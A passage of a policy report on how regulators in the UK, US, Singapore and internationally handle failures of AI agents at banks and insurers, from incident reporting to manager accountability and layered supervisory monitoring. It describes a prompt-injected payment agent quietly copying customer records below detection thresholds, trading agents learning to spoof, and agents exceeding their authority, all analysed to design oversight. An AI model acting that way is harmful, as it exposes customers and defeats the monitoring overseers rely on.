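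The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) notes that the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests ranking systems by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given them, regardless of how sophisticated they are. On that view, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text.

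The OCC's supervisory framework covers much of what the resilience template would require. Under the framework, banks may document and test how they would detect, contain and suspend an agent, operate without it and repair the damage, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also covers outside agents that interact with the bank through its channels, and suggests monitoring average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

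But the framework uses the word "may". It creates no requirements or expectations for banks, and it applies only to banks the OCC supervises. It gives examiners good questions to ask about the payment-repair agent. But if a bank replied that it takes eight hours to detect a failure of its agent and considers this acceptable, the examiner would have no published standard to cite and would have to show that the practice was unsafe or unlawful.

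### Unfair treatment and the Consumer Duty

Most of these rules concern the safety of the firm or the reliability of its systems, but the FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, covers what happens to customers. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also monitor outcomes, including whether some groups of customers fare worse than others.

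The Duty has no minimum number of victims and does not depend on an outage, so it covers an agent that treats one group slightly worse for months. Equality law also applies if the group has a protected characteristic, such as race or disability. But this kind of treatment is hard to notice. In the earlier example, an insurer's agent refers 6% of claims from one district for fraud investigation and 2% of claims from everywhere else. If the district produces 50 claims a week, the insurer would expect three referrals in one week instead of one, and that difference could easily be chance.

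After four weeks and 200 claims, the insurer would expect 12 referrals instead of four. An alarm set at nine would have about an 85% chance of catching the difference. It would also go off by chance about 2% of the time in a district the agent treated normally. If the insurer watched 50 districts, it would get about one false alarm every four weeks, which a small team could investigate.

That works because the insurer knows where its customers live. It may not know which of them are disabled or what their ethnic backgrounds are. If the agent misreads letters from people with a particular illness, the insurer could compare referral rates for every district in the country without finding the problem. The insurer would be breaking a rule that plainly applies, possibly for years.

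The Duty also leaves out larger business customers. If the payment-repair agent corrupted a big company's payroll run, the company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the bank, even though its employees would be the ones waiting to be paid.

### Whether a manager can answer for an agent

Under the senior managers regime, regulators can take action against a manager as well as the firm. They have to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent the breach.

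This test concerns the arrangements around the agent, so a manager does not have to predict each of the agent's choices, just as a head of payments does not have to foresee each mistake by an employee. If the manager gave the agent the narrowest workable permissions, had it tested on the bank's own payments, set up working alarms and made sure the night shift could switch it off, the manager would have a good defence when an update went wrong. The defence would be much weaker if the agent had reached payroll through an old account that nobody had checked.

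In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank adequately managed and supervised its arrangement with its main IT supplier before TSB's 2018 failure. A manager who accepted a model provider's word that an update was safe, without testing it, could be in a similar position.

Records could help or hurt the manager. For example, if an employee had to approve each large refund and the log shows that every approval came within three seconds, the log is evidence that the safeguard did not work and that the manager could have known.

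Responsibility for one agent can also be spread across several managers. The executive in charge of operations has overall responsibility for resilience and incident reporting, another senior manager is responsible for model risk, and a third runs the business that uses the agent. Each could believe that someone else had checked the agent's permissions. The bank can avoid this by making one senior manager responsible for each agent that can move money or turn customers away.

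Regulators can act against a manager under this test only if the firm has broken a rule. If no rule covers what the agent did, they cannot use the test to hold a manager responsible, even with better records.

### Six failures compared

The table applies the UK rules to six failures. The last column names the main gap, although most failures have more than one.

| Failure | Rules that apply | What triggers them | What they leave uncovered | Main gap |
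|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider has an outage | Resilience, supplier and incident reporting rules | A service stops and the harm could become serious | A provider that the Treasury has not designated has no duty to report to financial regulators | No rule applies to the provider |
| A faulty update misdirects payments | Incident reporting, model risk rules, Consumer Duty | For reporting, a risk of intolerable harm to consumers or a threat to the firm | Updates that cause too few errors to report | Trigger not met |
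| An agent exceeds its authority without loss | The general duty to notify the FCA | A matter of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice | Most near misses | Trigger not met |
| An agent slowly treats one group of customers unfairly | Consumer Duty, equality law | Worse outcomes that the firm could have foreseen, or unlawful discrimination | Groups that the firm does not record or compare | Nobody notices |
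| A criminal hijacks an agent | Incident reporting, data protection law | Serious disruption, or exposure of customers' data | Misuse that looks like the agent's normal work | Nobody notices |
| A customer's own agent causes a loss | Payment and fraud reimbursement rules | The customer did not consent, or a criminal deceived the customer | The agent's provider, if it needs no licence | No rule applies to the provider |

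The outage is the only failure that existing rules cover from start to finish. The bank notices it at once, knows which limit applies and has a tested response.

A failure can meet a rule's trigger and still go undetected. Suppose hidden instructions make the payment-repair agent copy 10,000 customer records to a criminal over a month. That would be a serious breach of confidentiality under any of these regimes. But the agent repairs 216,000 payments in a month of continuous running and reads at least one customer record for each, so the theft raises the number of records it reads by less than 5%. The agent also uses its own account and has permission to read the records it copies. The bank would catch the theft only if its software matched each record the agent opened to the payment it was supposed to repair.

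Better monitoring by the bank would not close the gap when the agent belongs to the customer. The agent's provider may have no duty to the bank or the customer beyond its own terms and ordinary consumer law.

Combining the rules adds less protection than it might seem to, because several of them can fail for the same reason. When a faulty update causes an agent to make mistakes, incident reporting, model risk rules and the Consumer Duty all depend on the bank knowing about those mistakes, so all three fail if the bank's monitoring does.

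### New guidance from international bodies and Singapore

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 "sound practices" for responsible AI adoption. The practices were aimed at senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported that agentic AI was among the risks the FSB had identified. The final version, released in mid-October, also has 12 practices. It is meant to help firms benefit from AI while managing the risks in ways that support the financial system's resilience, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

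*Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) describes the practices as ones that firms "should consider". The FSB has no power to enforce them, and they do not change any of the triggers in the table. Their main effect may be on individual managers. A regulator deciding what steps were reasonable could look at what international authorities had recommended before the incident, and a manager who had followed the practices would have evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

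Singapore has proposed a more complete set of expectations. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply controls in proportion to that rating. The controls would cover fairness, human oversight, suppliers, testing, monitoring and changes to the system.

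These guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, including insurers and small banks, which the UK's model risk principles leave out. Breaking a guideline in Singapore is not an offence, but the regulator can take it into account when it assesses a firm. The guidelines would therefore be weaker than binding rules but stronger than the US agencies' guidance, which firms can ignore without direct consequence. They would still not apply to a provider of consumer agents that was not a financial institution.

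### The Mills Review and AI-based supervision

The FCA published the Mills Review in July 2026. Its author, FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, argues that as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, risks move from harm within one firm towards harm across the system, according to Banking Dive. He wants the FCA to strengthen its oversight of the whole system, monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt its framework. The review also tells firms to manage the terms on which outside systems can see data, start actions and trigger the firm's processes. A bank that followed this advice would have some protection against customers' agents even while the agents' providers remained unregulated.

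Mills also proposes that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which it would use AI agents for some of its own work. Rathi said in June that the FCA was looking at agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring for market abuse in wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. Supervising the agents inside banks would require data that firms do not currently send to the FCA.

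Kurshan and colleagues describe what such a system might look like, with four layers of oversight:

- Software beside each model checks its actions and can block them within milliseconds.
- The firm runs its own layer, which collects these results and applies the firm's policies and the law of each country.
- Regulators run agents that receive anonymised data from many firms and look for patterns across them.
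- Independent auditors run further checks on the whole arrangement.

They illustrate the design with a case in which trading agents learn to spoof, placing orders they intend to cancel to mislead other traders.

The regulators' layer could help with failures that no single bank would notice. Suppose 30 banks use the same model, and each normally finds an average of three misdirected payments a day. A faulty update raises the average to five. Each bank already found five or more on nearly one day in five before the update, so it would have no reason for alarm. But the total across all 30 banks would rise from about 90 a day to about 150, which would almost never happen by chance. A regulator with daily figures from every bank could see the problem on the first day.

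Adding up misdirected payments across banks would not require an AI agent, since a spreadsheet could total 30 numbers, but every bank would have to count the payments in the same way and report them daily. An agent would be more useful for finding patterns nobody had thought to count. It would also raise false alarms, and a supervisor would have to explain to a bank why software had singled it out. If the regulator's agent ran on the same model as the banks' agents, it might also share their blind spots. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and decentralised components, partly to make it less likely that one successful attack disables the oversight.

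The four layers address a near miss only if the firm's own software recognises it and passes it on. They also depend on each agent belonging to a regulated firm, which is not true of many agents that customers will use.

### The argument that existing rules are enough

Many firms have held that existing rules are enough if firms and supervisors apply them well, and for a long time the UK regulators did too. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues that US examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' AI operates safely.

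The six failures support this view. The law already forbids the insurer from treating one district's customers unfairly, and a new rule about AI would repeat the ban without helping anyone detect the unfair treatment. The definition of an operational incident already covers misdirected payments. Rules written for today's agents could also become outdated. Rathi told the June audience that legislation would never keep up with the technology and that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

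New rules also cost money. Some respondents to the PRA's consultation on incident reporting said DORA had cost far more to implement than the PRA expected for its own proposals. A small insurer that spends more on reporting has less left for monitoring its AI claims agent.

The argument is weakest where there is no rule to apply. Supervisors cannot apply the model risk principles to a small bank that the principles exclude, or hold a software company outside financial regulation accountable for a customer's agent. Near misses are less clear, because the general duty to notify the FCA might cover them. The FCA could settle this without a new law by telling firms which near misses it wants them to report.

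Much also depends on whether firms apply the rules well. Many firms in the 2026 survey did not monitor their AI systems live or track the effect on customers. A firm that does neither could have a written policy for every rule in the table and still miss the unfair claims agent, the hijacked agent and the faulty update. Supervisors could use their existing powers to ask for evidence of monitoring, such as how long a firm took to find errors it planted itself.

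Waiting is risky for the firms that favour it. Hsu and colleagues warn that if an agent causes serious harm before regulators and firms have a common way to describe and compare agents, regulators will probably respond with blunt measures that also hold back useful agents. A ban on agents that edit payments, for example, would apply even to banks that use them carefully.
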